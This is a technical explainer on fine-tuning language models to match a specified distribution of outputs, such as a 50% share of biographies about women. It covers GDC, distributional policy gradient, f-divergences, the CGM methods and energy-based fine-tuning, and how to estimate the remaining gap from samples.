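# How closely fine-tuned language models match a specified distribution of outputs

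## What does it mean to give a language model a target distribution?

Distributional control adjusts a language model so that its outputs, taken together, have chosen statistics. For instance, half of the biographies it writes might be about women. The adjusted model should otherwise stay as close as possible to the original. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) set out the general framework, called Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* and proposed it as a remedy for social bias in language models. GDC is attractive because the ideal result has an exact mathematical description before training begins, but the trained model only approximates that ideal. Understanding the size and causes of the gap requires a precise statement of the ideal.

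### Texts, features and moments

An autoregressive language model, the usual kind, writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over complete texts. We write a(x) for the probability that the *base model*, the model before fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), assigns to a text x. These probabilities sum to 1 over all texts. Drawing a text from the model and computing a(x) for a given text both take little compute.

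A *feature*, φ, is a function that assigns a number to a complete text. It can be binary, with φ(x) = 1 if the text x is about a woman and 0 if not, or graded, like a sentiment classifier's score. A feature's *moment* is its average over all the texts the model can generate, weighted by their probability. For a binary feature, the moment is the share of generated texts for which φ(x) = 1.

A constraint sets a moment to a requested value, called the *target moment*. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a model that should write only about sports and should mention a female character in half of its texts. The sports requirement has a target moment of 1. Since a yes/no feature never exceeds 1, its average can reach 1 only if every text is about sports. A requirement like this, which each text must meet, is a *pointwise constraint*. The requirement about female characters is a *distributional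 constraint* because it concerns the whole set of texts, so no single text can meet it or break it.

Social bias often lies in the distribution of outputs. With biographies, the complaint is that about 93 in every 100 are not about women, though there is nothing wrong with any one biography of a man. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021), in a plain-language account of the same work, point out that methods that impose a property on every output would only replace one bias with another.

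### Why a score for each text is not enough

The standard way to steer a language model is reinforcement learning, which gives each text x a reward r(x) and trains the model to raise its average reward. Suppose the goal is for half of the biographies a model writes to be about women, and each biography of a woman gets a reward of 1 while every other biography gets 0. A model that writes only about women then gets an average reward of 1, and a balanced model gets 0.5. If both kinds of biography get the same reward, the balanced model gets the same average reward as the all-female model, the all-male model and the original biased model.

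A more sophisticated reward does not solve this problem. The average reward of a mixture lies between the averages of its parts, so a balanced mixture can never score higher than the better of its two halves. If the mixture is optimal, each half is also optimal on its own. If no two texts receive the same reward, the optimal strategy is to produce only the highest-scoring text. Khalifa and colleagues remark that ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this outcome only because the networks have limited capacity, and they show that it sometimes happens anyway. In one comparison, they trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with a reward that combined a text's probability under the base model with whether a classifier judged the text very positive. The trained model produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples.

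### The closest distribution that meets the constraints

A share of 50% is by itself a weak requirement. A model that knows two biographies by heart, one of Marie Curie and one of Isaac Newton, and recites either with equal probability, meets it perfectly and is useless. Hence the second demand, closeness to the base model, from which the new distribution inherits its fluency and variety. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution c it is

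D(c‖a) = Σₓ c(x) · ln( c(x) / a(x) ).

The KL divergence D(c‖a) is the average, over texts drawn from c, of the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under c to its probability under a. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if c produces texts that a could never produce, and D(c‖a) generally differs from D(a‖c). Other measures would work in principle, but *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025), which poses the same problem for image, protein and text models, uses KL divergence because it is tractable.

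The problem is now to find, among all distributions that have the requested moments, the one with the smallest D(c‖a). This generalises the maximum entropy principle of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which one recovers by letting a give every text the same probability. The solution, the *target distribution* p, has a simple form:

P(x) = a(x) · exp(λ·φ(x)),  p(x) = P(x) / Z.

Here λ contains a *tilt weight* for each feature, and λ·φ(x) is the sum of the features of x, each multiplied by its weight. A positive weight makes texts that score high on the feature more probable, and a negative weight makes them less probable. The scores P(x) do not sum to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z. Machine-learning researchers call an unnormalised distribution like P an *energy-based model*.

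Why this form? The constraints concern only the features. Two texts with the same feature values are interchangeable as far as the constraints go, so there is no reason to change their relative probability, and any gratuitous change costs divergence. The correction to a(x) can therefore depend only on φ(x). That it should be exponential follows from a short argument, for which Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a version without calculus. Taking logarithms,

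ln( p(x) / a(x) ) = λ·φ(x) − ln Z.

The right-hand side is linear in the features, so its average under any distribution depends only on that distribution's moments. But every candidate c that meets the constraints has the same moments as p. The average of ln(p/a) is thus the same under c as under p, where it equals D(p‖a). Write ln(c/a) as ln(c/p) + ln(p/a), average under c, and the result is

D(c‖a) = D(c‖p) + D(p‖a).

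Khalifa and colleagues call this the Pythagorean identity, with divergences in place of squared lengths. Since D(c‖p) is positive unless c and p coincide, p is the unique closest distribution. D(c‖p) is also exactly how much a candidate c changes beyond what the request requires.

All this assumes that the requested moments are attainable. For example, no distribution can have 30% of biographies about women and 40% about women scientists. Khalifa and colleagues require only that some distribution meet all the constraints at once. Smith and colleagues also require the target to lie in the relative interior of the attainable moments (roughly, off their edge), which guarantees finite tilt weights. A target of 50% women meets this condition if the base model produces some biographies about women and some that are not. A target of 100% is on the edge, so λ grows without limit, and the solution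 is the base model restricted to biographies about women, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

### A worked example: from 7.4% to 50%

For their experiments on bias, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies to produce the base model a. Their feature for "about a woman" is based on the proportion of female pronouns (she, her, hers, herself) among all the pronouns in the text. By this rule, 7.4% of the model's biographies were about women. Earlier research cited in the paper put women's share of the biographies on English Wikipedia at 18.58%. The comparison needs caution because the pronoun rule is crude and the team measured the model's share with nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step and so draws from a distribution slightly different from a. The arithmetic below takes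 7.4% as exact.

The target moment is 50%. Under P, a biography of a woman has its probability multiplied by exp(λ), and any other biography keeps the probability it had. For the two groups to come out equal,

0.074 · exp(λ) = 0.926, so λ = ln(0.926 / 0.074) ≈ 2.53 and exp(λ) ≈ 12.5.

| | Share under a | Multiplied by exp(λφ) | Divided by Z = 1.852 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a woman | 0.074 | 0.926 | 0.50 |
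| Other | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.50 |

The probability of each biography of a woman rises by a factor of about 12.5 relative to the others. After the division by Z, each is about 6.8 times as probable as before, and every other biography is about 0.54 times as probable. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same. For example, if biographies of female painters are twice as probable as those of female chemists under the base model, they are also twice as probable under the target.

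The distance from the base model is

D(p‖a) = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.074) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.926) ≈ 0.65 nats.

This number is small, especially since it covers a whole text. Averaged over the 40 tokens that the team generated per sample in its evaluations, it is less than 0.02 nats per token. A target in which every biography is about a woman would instead give ln(1 / 0.074), or 2.6 nats for the whole text. So if a model has difficulty learning to write 50% female biographies, the distance to the target is not an obvious cause.

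A model could reach 50% women but lose half of its repertoire of female biographies (half by probability, say the shorter ones) and make the rest twice as frequent to compensate. It would still match the target moment exactly, so counting women would not reveal the loss. Its excess divergence would be 0.5 · ln 2, about 0.35 nats, which by the Pythagorean identity brings its distance from the base model to 0.99 nats.

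The argument about rewards also needs a qualification, because reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for departing from the base model a. The model then maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a. Dymetman shows that the optimum is proportional to a(x) · exp(r(x)/β), which has the same form as the target distribution. In the example, a reward of βλ for each female biography and zero for every other output therefore makes the balanced distribution the exact optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point for a mixture of two bell curves, using a reward that is positive where the base model gives an output too little probability and negative where it gives too much.

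So a reward on single texts can express the request, but only once somebody has worked out λ, which depends on the base model. The reward in the example multiplies the odds of a female biography by 12.5. With the same reward and penalty, the optimum for a base model that already writes 20% female biographies is 76%, because the target of half was used only to calculate λ for the original base model and is not part of the reward itself.

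### Fitting the tilt weights

With one yes/no feature, we can solve for the weight λ in a line of algebra. With several overlapping features, or graded ones, there is generally no formula for the weights, and changing one weight shifts the other moments too. Khalifa and colleagues therefore estimate the weights from samples, using self-normalised importance sampling.

They first draw a large number N of texts from the base model (20,000 in the experiments with distributional constraints) and compute the features of each. For any trial value of λ, text xⱼ gets an *importance weight* wⱼ = exp(λ·φ(xⱼ)), which is the ratio P(xⱼ)/a(xⱼ). The estimate of the moment under the target is then the weighted average

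μ̂(λ) = Σⱼ wⱼ φ(xⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ.

The method is self-normalised because it divides by the sum of the weights, which removes the need to know Z. In the biography example, a typical sample of 20,000 texts contains 1,480 about women. At λ = 2.53, each of these has a weight of 12.5, and each of the other 18,520 texts has a weight of 1. Both groups then have a total weight of 18,520, so the weighted share of texts about women is 50%.

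The last step is to find the λ at which μ̂(λ) equals the target moments. Khalifa and colleagues do this by gradient descent on the squared difference between the two. Changing λ changes only the weights on the texts, so the search requires no further generation. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023), whose paper *disco* describes an open-source toolkit for these methods, instead use gradient descent on the KL divergence from the true target. Its gradient is the current moment minus the target moment, so λ goes up when the weighted share of women is too low. Smith and colleagues write the search as a concave maximisation, in which any local maximum is also a global one.

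The resulting formula gives the ratio of the target probabilities of any two texts, but it can't generate text by itself. Sampling from p one token at a time would require knowing, at each step, how likely each possible next token is to lead to a biography of a woman, and neither a nor λ gives this directly. Another autoregressive model, the *fine-tuned model* π, is therefore trained to approximate p.

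"The share of women" can refer to three different quantities. The specified moment is the chosen value, 50%. The moment of the fitted target is the share under p with the estimated λ. It need not be exactly 50%, because Khalifa and colleagues stopped their search once the squared difference fell below 0.01, which for a single feature allows a discrepancy of up to ten percentage points. The moment of the trained model is the share in what π writes, and in the biography experiment it ended well short of 50%. Smith and colleagues note that a given network may be unable to represent p. *Moment error* is the difference between the trained model's moment and the specified one, so it includes both the error in the fitted target and the failure of π to match that target. These can offset each other. If the fitted target is at 55% and the model falls five points short of it, the moment error is zero.

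## How is a model fine-tuned towards the target?

### Why the formula for P cannot write text

The scores P(x) apply to complete texts, but a language model has to choose each token before the text is complete. Suppose the text so far is h and t is a candidate for the next token. Under the target distribution, the probability of t is

p(t | h) = a(t | h) · V(ht) / V(h),

where V(h) is the average of exp(λ·φ(x)) over the texts that the base model might produce from the opening h. In the biography example, exp(λ·φ(x)) is 12.5 for a biography of a woman and 1 for any other, so V(h) depends only on how likely the opening is to lead to a biography of a woman. Before the first token that probability is 7.4%, and V is 1.85, the same as Z. If a first token raises it to 20%, V rises to 3.3, and the token should be 3.3 / 1.85 ≈ 1.8 times as probable as under the base model. A token that rules out a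 biography of a woman should be 0.54 times as probable.

Computing V exactly requires a sum over all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. Knowing Z does not help much, because Z is only the value of V for the empty opening. Khalifa and colleagues note that with Z one can compute p(x) for a given text but still cannot draw a text from p. They also consider Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some text, proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one according to the ratio of the P scores. The resulting texts eventually follow p, but it is hard to tell when they have begun to, and the process can be extremely slow.

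Fine-tuning does most of this work during training. The network learns next-token probabilities that approximate the corrected ones. Smith and colleagues point out that sampling from it then takes no more computation than sampling from the base model. The training methods below all compute the features and probabilities of generated texts and learn from them. None of them needs the derivative of a feature, so φ can be a pronoun count, a classifier or any other program that returns a number.

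### Distributional policy gradient

Khalifa and colleagues train π to lower the forward KL divergence, D(p‖π) = Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / π(x) ). Only the part −Σₓ p(x) · ln π(x) depends on π. This is the cross-entropy, the usual loss in language-model training, with p in the place of the training corpus. Given a supply of texts from p, we could simply train on them. *Distributional policy gradient* (DPG), an algorithm that Parshakova and colleagues published in 2019, makes do with texts from another distribution q, the *proposal*, and corrects for the difference with importance weights. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters of π, and E for an average over texts drawn from the distribution in the subscript,

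∇D(p‖π) = −Σₓ p(x) · ∇ln π(x) = −(1/Z) · E_q[ (P(x)/q(x)) · ∇ln π(x) ].

The proposal q can be any distribution that gives some probability to every text p can produce. At each step, DPG draws a text x from q, computes the weight P(x)/q(x), and changes the parameters to raise ln π(x) in proportion to the weight. The factor 1/Z only rescales the step.

At the start of training in the biography example, q and π both equal the base model. The weights are therefore the same ones used to fit λ, and the few biographies of women count as much in total as all the others. On average, the update is then the same as in ordinary training on a balanced collection of biographies.

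If q stays at the base model, the weights stay as uneven as they were at the start, and a few heavily weighted texts determine each update. Khalifa and colleagues therefore introduced a KL-adaptive version of DPG, which improves the proposal q during training. It starts with q = a and updates π on a series of texts from q. If the estimated D(p‖π) is then smaller than the estimated D(p‖q), π replaces q for the next round. Otherwise q stays, so a π that has got worse becomes the source of new samples only if the estimates are wrong. The comparison does not require Z, because π is closer to p than q is exactly when the average of ln( π(x)/q(x) ) over texts from q, each weighted by P(x)/q(x), is positive. As q approaches p, all the weights approach the same number, Z.

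The name "policy gradient" comes from reinforcement learning, where the model is a policy and the gradient of its average reward is E_π[ R(x) · ∇ln π(x) ]. When q = π, the DPG update has this form, with P(x)/π(x) in place of the reward R(x). But *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) explains that DPG does not maximise the average of P(x)/π(x). An ordinary reward stays fixed while the model learns, whereas P(x)/π(x) changes with π, and the DPG update leaves that change out. The average of P(x)/π(x) over texts from π is Σₓ P(x) = Z for any model that can produce every text with a positive score, so training such a model cannot increase it.

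The resemblance is still useful, because it lets DPG borrow a remedy for noise. Suppose training has succeeded and π = p. Every text then has the weight Z, and the average update is zero, because the probabilities must keep summing to 1 and cannot all go up. In a finite batch the upward pushes do not cancel exactly, so the model keeps moving at random. Reinforcement learning reduces such noise by subtracting a *baseline*, typically the average reward, from each reward. Korbak and colleagues do the same for DPG, where the average weight is Z. When the texts come from a separate proposal, the right amount to subtract is Z·π(x)/q(x), and the factor in the update becomes

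P(x)/q(x) − Z·π(x)/q(x) = Z · (p(x) − π(x)) / q(x).

The average update is the same as before, but the factor is now positive for texts that π produces too rarely, negative for texts it produces too often, and zero for texts it produces at the target rate. At the start of the biography example, the factor is 10.7 for each biography of a woman and −0.85 for each other biography. The baseline, Z, does not depend on π, so its estimate can pool samples from the whole of training, whereas the average reward in reinforcement learning needs a new estimate each time the model changes. Korbak and colleagues report better and more stable training with the baseline than without it.

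### Rewards with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an optimum proportional to a(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Korbak and colleagues show that such training is itself a way of matching that distribution. It maximises

J(π) = E_π[ r(x) − β · ln( π(x)/a(x) ) ].

Call the optimum p_r, with normalising constant Z_r. Its reverse KL divergence from π is

D(π‖p_r) = E_π[ ln π(x) − ln a(x) − r(x)/β + ln Z_r ] = ln Z_r − J(π)/β.

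Because Z_r and β do not depend on π, any change to π that raises J lowers D(π‖p_r) by a proportional amount, and the model with the highest J has the lowest D(π‖p_r). This holds for any set of models, so if the network cannot represent p_r, training with a KL penalty aims for the representable model with the smallest reverse KL.

The penalised reward contains ln π(x), so it changes with the model, as the DPG weight does. The ordinary policy gradient omits this dependence but is still exactly correct here, because the average of ∇ln π(x) over texts sampled from π is zero.

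With the reward βλ·φ(x), DPG and penalised reinforcement learning have the same target p, but DPG minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. Korbak and colleagues object that the target in reinforcement learning is only implicit in the choice of r, and that β has no clear meaning. This criticism is fair for rewards chosen for other reasons, but it does not apply when λ has first been fitted to the requested moments.

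### When the network cannot reach the target

If the network can represent p exactly, both directions of KL divergence have their minimum at p. If it cannot, the choice of divergence affects which compromise counts as best. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, put the two directions into a larger family. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0. The corresponding *f-divergence* is

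D_f(π‖p) = Σₓ p(x) · f( π(x)/p(x) ) + f′(∞) · s,

where the sum covers the texts with p(x) > 0, s is the total probability that π gives to texts with p(x) = 0, and f′(∞) is the slope that f approaches for very large arguments. Go and colleagues prove that the gradient always has the same form:

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[ f′( π(x)/p(x) ) · ∇ln π(x) ].

Training thus works like a policy gradient in which a text x has reward −f′(π(x)/p(x)). Go and colleagues call this reward the pseudo-reward and the method f-DPG. If f(t) = −ln t, the pseudo-reward is p(x)/π(x) and the method is DPG. If f(t) = t ln t, the pseudo-reward is ln(p(x)/π(x)) − 1 and the method is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

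A trained model can have *stray mass*, which is probability on texts outside the target, or *missing mass*, which is target texts that it fails to produce. Two hypothetical models can illustrate how the divergences measure these errors. The first puts 20% of its output on texts outside the target and otherwise keeps the target's proportions. The second never produces texts that make up 20% of the target, and raises the probability of the remaining texts in proportion.

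| Divergence | f(t) | 20% stray mass | 20% missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, D(p‖π) | −ln t | 0.22 | infinite |
| Reverse KL, D(π‖p) | t ln t | infinite | 0.22 |
| Total variation distance | ½ · abs(1 − t) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t ln(2t/(t+1)) + ln(2/(t+1)) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Stray mass adds nothing directly to the forward KL, since f′(∞) is zero. The 0.22 nats arise indirectly, because the target texts have only 80% of the probability they should have, and −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Missing mass has an equally small effect on the reverse KL. Both defects have the same effect on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. The same is true of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, defined here as the sum of the KL divergences of p and π from their average.

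A neural language model gives at least a tiny probability to every text, so no single text can make its forward KL infinite, though the forward KL can be very large. Reverse KL can still be infinite. Under a pointwise constraint, such as a requirement that every text contain a certain word, p(x) is exactly zero for any text without the word. Every neural language model puts some stray mass on such texts, which makes its reverse KL infinite, so Go and colleagues could not use reverse KL for these targets. Reinforcement learning avoids the infinity by changing the target. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for texts with the word, the new target multiplies the odds that a text contains the word by e¹⁰, about 22,000. "Amazing" appeared in about one in a thousand GPT-2 samples, so it would appear in 96% of texts at the optimum, but "Wikileaks", which appeared in eight in a million, would appear in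 only 15%.

The divergences also differ in how they correct individual texts. If a text is 100 times as probable under the target as under π, its pseudo-reward, relative to a text with the right probability, is 99 under forward KL, 4.6 under reverse KL, 3.9 under Jensen–Shannon and 0.5 under total variation. If it is only a hundredth as probable under the target as under π, the pseudo-rewards are −0.99, −4.6, −0.68 and −0.5. Forward KL reacts most strongly to texts that π makes too improbable. But training samples come from π and rarely include such texts, so large corrections are infrequent and the gradient is noisy. Reverse KL pushes the model hard away from texts with low target probability, which Go and colleagues connect with a collapse onto part of the target. The pseudo-reward for total variation cannot become extreme, but it jumps between −0.5 and 0.5 when π(x) passes p(x), which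 produces noise even when the model is nearly right. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward has no such jump and rises only logarithmically. In Go and colleagues' experiments, Jensen–Shannon was usually a compromise between reverse KL, which gave high feature scores but low diversity, and forward KL, which gave low scores but high diversity.

Using total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence requires an estimate of Z, because the pseudo-reward depends on p(x)/π(x) in such a way that Z does more than multiply it by a constant or add a constant to it. Go and colleagues estimate Z by averaging P(x)/π(x) over the texts generated in training.

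None of these losses specifically penalizes errors in the moments. Suppose again that a model misses 20% of a balanced target. If all the missing texts are biographies of women, its share of women falls to 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%. If only half of them are, the share stays at 50%. The reverse KL is 0.22 nats in both cases.

### CGM-reward and CGM-relax

Smith and colleagues propose two fine-tuning methods, which they call CGM ("calibrating generative models"). One trains the model towards an estimated target distribution, and the other penalises the moment error directly.

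CGM-reward first draws N texts from the base model and estimates the tilt weights from them. Calling the estimate λ̂, it then minimises

L_reward(π) = D(π‖a) − E_π[ λ̂·φ(x) ],

which, up to a constant, is the reverse KL divergence from π to the fitted target. It is reinforcement learning with the reward λ̂·φ(x) and β = 1. Each step draws M texts from the current model and computes for each text the score ln( π(x)/a(x) ) − λ̂·φ(x). From each score it subtracts the average score of the other M − 1 texts, and it lowers the probability of texts for which the result is positive. At the fitted target all texts have the same score, −ln Z, so every update is zero whatever the batch.

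Any error in λ̂ carries over to the model. If 7.4% of the base model's texts have a yes/no feature and the target is 50%, an estimate from 20,000 texts typically puts the fitted target off by about 0.7 percentage points. With 100 texts, the typical error is almost ten points. An estimate exists only if the target moments lie inside the region spanned by the features of the sampled texts. For a yes/no feature, this means the sample must contain texts with and without the feature. If a feature occurs in one text out of 10,000, a sample of 2,500 texts contains no example of it 78% of the time. Constraining many features at once also makes the condition harder to meet, even when each feature is common.

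CGM-relax needs no such estimate. Let μ* be the target moments. The loss is

L_relax(π) = ‖ E_π[φ(x)] − μ* ‖² + ρ · D(π‖a),

the sum of the squared moment errors plus the KL divergence from the base model, multiplied by a *penalty weight* ρ.

The squared error is harder to estimate than it looks. If φ̄ is the average feature in a batch of M texts, then ‖φ̄ − μ*‖² is on average too large, because φ̄ varies from batch to batch even when the model is perfect. For a yes/no feature with a true share μ, the excess is μ(1 − μ)/M. A model that exactly meets a target of 20% has, with batches of 20, an average squared error of 0.008, as if it were nine percentage points off. Nor is this a constant that training could ignore. Lopsided models vary less, so the uncorrected loss favours them, and in this example its moment term is lowest at a share of 18.4%. Smith and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting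 an estimate of the excess from the same batch:

‖φ̄ − μ*‖² − (1/(M(M−1))) · Σₘ ‖φ(xₘ) − φ̄‖².

The corrected estimate can be negative for a particular batch, but its average is the true squared error.

The gradient needs a similar adjustment because the square of an average is not an average over single texts. Smith and colleagues multiply each term φ(xₘ) − μ* by the ratio of the text's probability under the model being updated to its probability under a frozen copy of the current model. At the moment of the update, each ratio equals 1 and its gradient is ∇ln π(xₘ). Differentiating the corrected formula with these ratios included gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the squared error.

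The gradient shows why CGM-relax can do without λ̂. Its effect is that of a reward on single texts with β = 1 and the tilt weights

λ_now = (2/ρ) · ( μ* − E_π[φ(x)] ).

The current moment error thus sets the tilt, which changes as the model learns. In the biography example with ρ = 0.1, λ_now starts at 8.5, far above the 2.53 that the target requires, so the share of women rises quickly. As the share rises, λ_now shrinks. At 50% it would be zero, leaving only the pull back towards the base model, so the two forces balance before the share reaches 50%. Smith and colleagues prove that, of all distributions, the one that minimises the relax loss is proportional to a(x) · exp(λ·φ(x)), where λ satisfies the equation above. At this minimum, the remaining moment error has size ρλ/2.

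In the biography example, the loss is lowest at a share of 39.5% for ρ = 0.1 and 48.8% for ρ = 0.01. So even a network that can represent every distribution ends with a moment error under CGM-relax. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to ρ, and the optimum approaches p as ρ approaches zero. If ρ were zero, any model with the right moments would minimise the loss, including one that only outputs two memorised biographies. A small ρ brings the moments closer to the target but lets the model move farther from the base, and Smith and colleagues choose ρ by training with several values. They suggest trying CGM-reward first when computing resources are limited, since it has no ρ to tune.

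### Matching the features of reference texts

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) introduces energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which also penalises the squared difference between feature averages. EBFT takes its target moments from reference texts, such as human translations or solutions to programming problems, instead of having a user choose them. For each prompt, EBFT compares the average features of the model's completions with the features of the reference completion.

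The features themselves are thousands of numbers without names. EBFT takes them from a frozen copy of the original model, by feeding it the prompt and a completion and recording its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. The reward for a generated completion y, compared with a reference completion y*, is

2φ(y)·φ(y*) − 2φ(y)·φ̄_others,

where φ̄_others is the average feature vector of the other completions that the model generated for the same prompt. The reward is high for a completion that resembles the reference and low for one that resembles the model's other attempts, which discourages the model from repeating a single good answer. The squared moment error in CGM-relax leads to the same expression on average, with μ* in the place of φ(y*).

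Jelassi and colleagues show that adding a KL penalty to the feature loss would make the optimum an exponential tilt of the original model, with separate tilt weights for each prompt. They did not use this penalty in their experiments, so the result applies to a related method, not the one they tested. In some runs, they combined the feature loss with ordinary cross-entropy on the reference texts.

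A user of GDC or CGM can request that 50% of biographies be about women without having a balanced collection of texts. With EBFT, the user would first have to assemble one, because a model trained on references in which 18% of biographies are about women learns that share, to the extent that the features capture it. But EBFT matches thousands of features, which constrains the model's output much more than matching one share does. If the features were rich enough for equal averages to imply equal distributions, a loss of zero would mean that the model had reproduced the reference distribution exactly. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesize that their features are this rich.

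The experiments compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the references token by token, and with reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing tests and translations for overlapping with the reference. The coding experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The figures below are each method's best results after training on programming questions with solutions.

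| | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Cross-entropy on held-out references | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at solving problems but worse at matching the references, while EBFT improved both. EBFT's advantage in accuracy over reinforcement learning was small and did not hold in every case. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning solved 52.9% of problems with a single random attempt, compared with 51.0% for EBFT. More surprisingly, EBFT had a lower cross-entropy than supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on cross-entropy, even when EBFT was trained without its cross-entropy term. On raw code without questions, however, the two methods were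 practically equal in cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501) and in feature loss (0.320 and 0.321).

The feature loss ranks the models but does not measure how far they are from the reference distribution. Each prompt has only one reference completion, so the loss includes an unknown constant from the natural variation among good completions, which even a perfect model could not remove. The frozen model's learned features may also matter less than expected, since replacing its weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly.

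During training, the model generated only eight tokens per completion, although the lower feature loss persisted in longer completions. The largest model had 7 billion parameters. EBFT is slower per update than supervised fine-tuning because the model must first generate the text it learns from.

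## How is the remaining gap measured?

### Counting generated texts

Moment error is the easiest part of the gap to measure. It is the average of the features over n generated texts, minus the target moment. For a yes/no feature with a true share μ, the standard error of the measured share is √(μ(1 − μ)/n), and about 95% of measurements fall within a margin of 1.96 standard errors of μ. Near a share of 50%, this margin is about ten percentage points with 100 texts and three with 1,000. Reducing it to one point takes 1.96² · 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600 texts. Rare features need fewer texts for a one-point margin, but that margin is of little use when the share itself is 1%. Measuring a 1% share to within a tenth of its value takes about 38,000 texts.

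When absolute errors are averaged over many prompts, noise biases the result upward, as it does with the squared error in CGM-relax. In an experiment on children's stories, Smith and colleagues measured the difference between the shares of female and male protagonists for each profession and averaged the absolute differences. With 100 stories per profession, even a perfectly balanced model would be expected to show an average difference of about eight percentage points. Smith and colleagues also averaged over five replicates of each model, which is useful because a margin of error computed from one model's texts does not cover the variation between training runs.

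Two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the sampling error. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to write only about scientists, half of them women, and reported 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) found 69.0% and 27.3% for the same model in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*. The shares of scientists differ by 5.7 points, but even with 1,000 texts, the margin of error on each would be less than three points. One possible cause is nucleus sampling, which changes the distribution being tested.

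### Estimating the distance to the target

A count covers only the chosen features. Comparing whole distributions requires p(x) = P(x)/Z, and therefore an estimate of Z. Khalifa and colleagues obtain one by importance sampling. Let q be a model that can both generate texts and compute their probabilities, x₁, …, x_N texts drawn from q, and wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) their weights. Then

Ẑ = (1/N) · Σᵢ wᵢ,

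D(p‖π) ≈ −ln Ẑ + (1/(N·Ẑ)) · Σᵢ wᵢ · ln( P(xᵢ)/π(xᵢ) ),

TVD(p, π) ≈ (1/(2N)) · Σᵢ abs( π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) − wᵢ/Ẑ ),

where TVD is the total variation distance. The sampler q may be the base model, the fine-tuned model π or a third model. The reverse KL divergence D(π‖p) is simpler. It equals ln Z minus the average of ln(P(x)/π(x)) over texts from π, so it needs importance weights only for Z.

In the biography example, suppose π produces 36.7% female biographies instead of 50% and keeps the base model's relative probabilities within each group. With q = π, each female biography has a weight of 2.52 and each other biography a weight of 1.46. The average weight over samples from π is 1.85, the correct value of Z. The total variation distance is 0.133, equal to the moment error, and the forward KL is 0.037 nats.

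The precision of the estimate depends on which model the texts are sampled from. With 20,000 texts from the base model, the estimated forward KL in this example has a standard error of about 0.008 nats, a fifth of the KL itself. With the same number of texts from π, the standard error would be below 0.001 nats, because π is closer to the target and its weights are more even.

### When the sampler misses part of the target

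Estimates from samples of π are reliable only if π covers the target. For example, a model might give a total probability of one in a million to texts that make up 20% of the target, and raise the probabilities of all other texts in proportion. An evaluator who draws 10,000 texts from this model has a 99% chance of seeing none of the underweighted ones. In that case, every weight equals 0.8·Z, so the estimate of Z is 20% too low, and the estimated forward KL and total variation distance are both zero, while their true values are 2.26 nats and 0.20.

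The estimator of Z is still correct on average, because in the remaining 1% of evaluations the sample includes a missing text, whose weight of 200,000·Z raises the estimate to about 21 times the true value. An evaluator who runs the procedure once will most likely get the wrong answer and see no noise to suggest it is wrong.

The usual warning signs do not appear either. *Effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted samples a weighted sample is equivalent to. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) defines one version as N divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. Here the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000. When q = π, the divergence in this formula equals the estimate of D(p‖π) given above. This estimate cannot exceed ln N, so 10,000 texts from π cannot yield an estimated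 forward KL above 9.2 nats, however far the model is from the target.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, examine two other checks. The first, a common practice, is to stop sampling once the estimated variance is small. They prove that, for any tolerance, this test passes with high probability at or before a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. They propose instead checking the largest weight as a fraction of the total, averaged over repeated samples. This fraction must be small for the estimate to be accurate, but they construct a case where it is small and the estimate is still inaccurate, because one point has half of the target's probability and the sampler seldom visits it. The check would also miss the error in the model above, since each of its 10,000 texts has 0.01% of the total weight.

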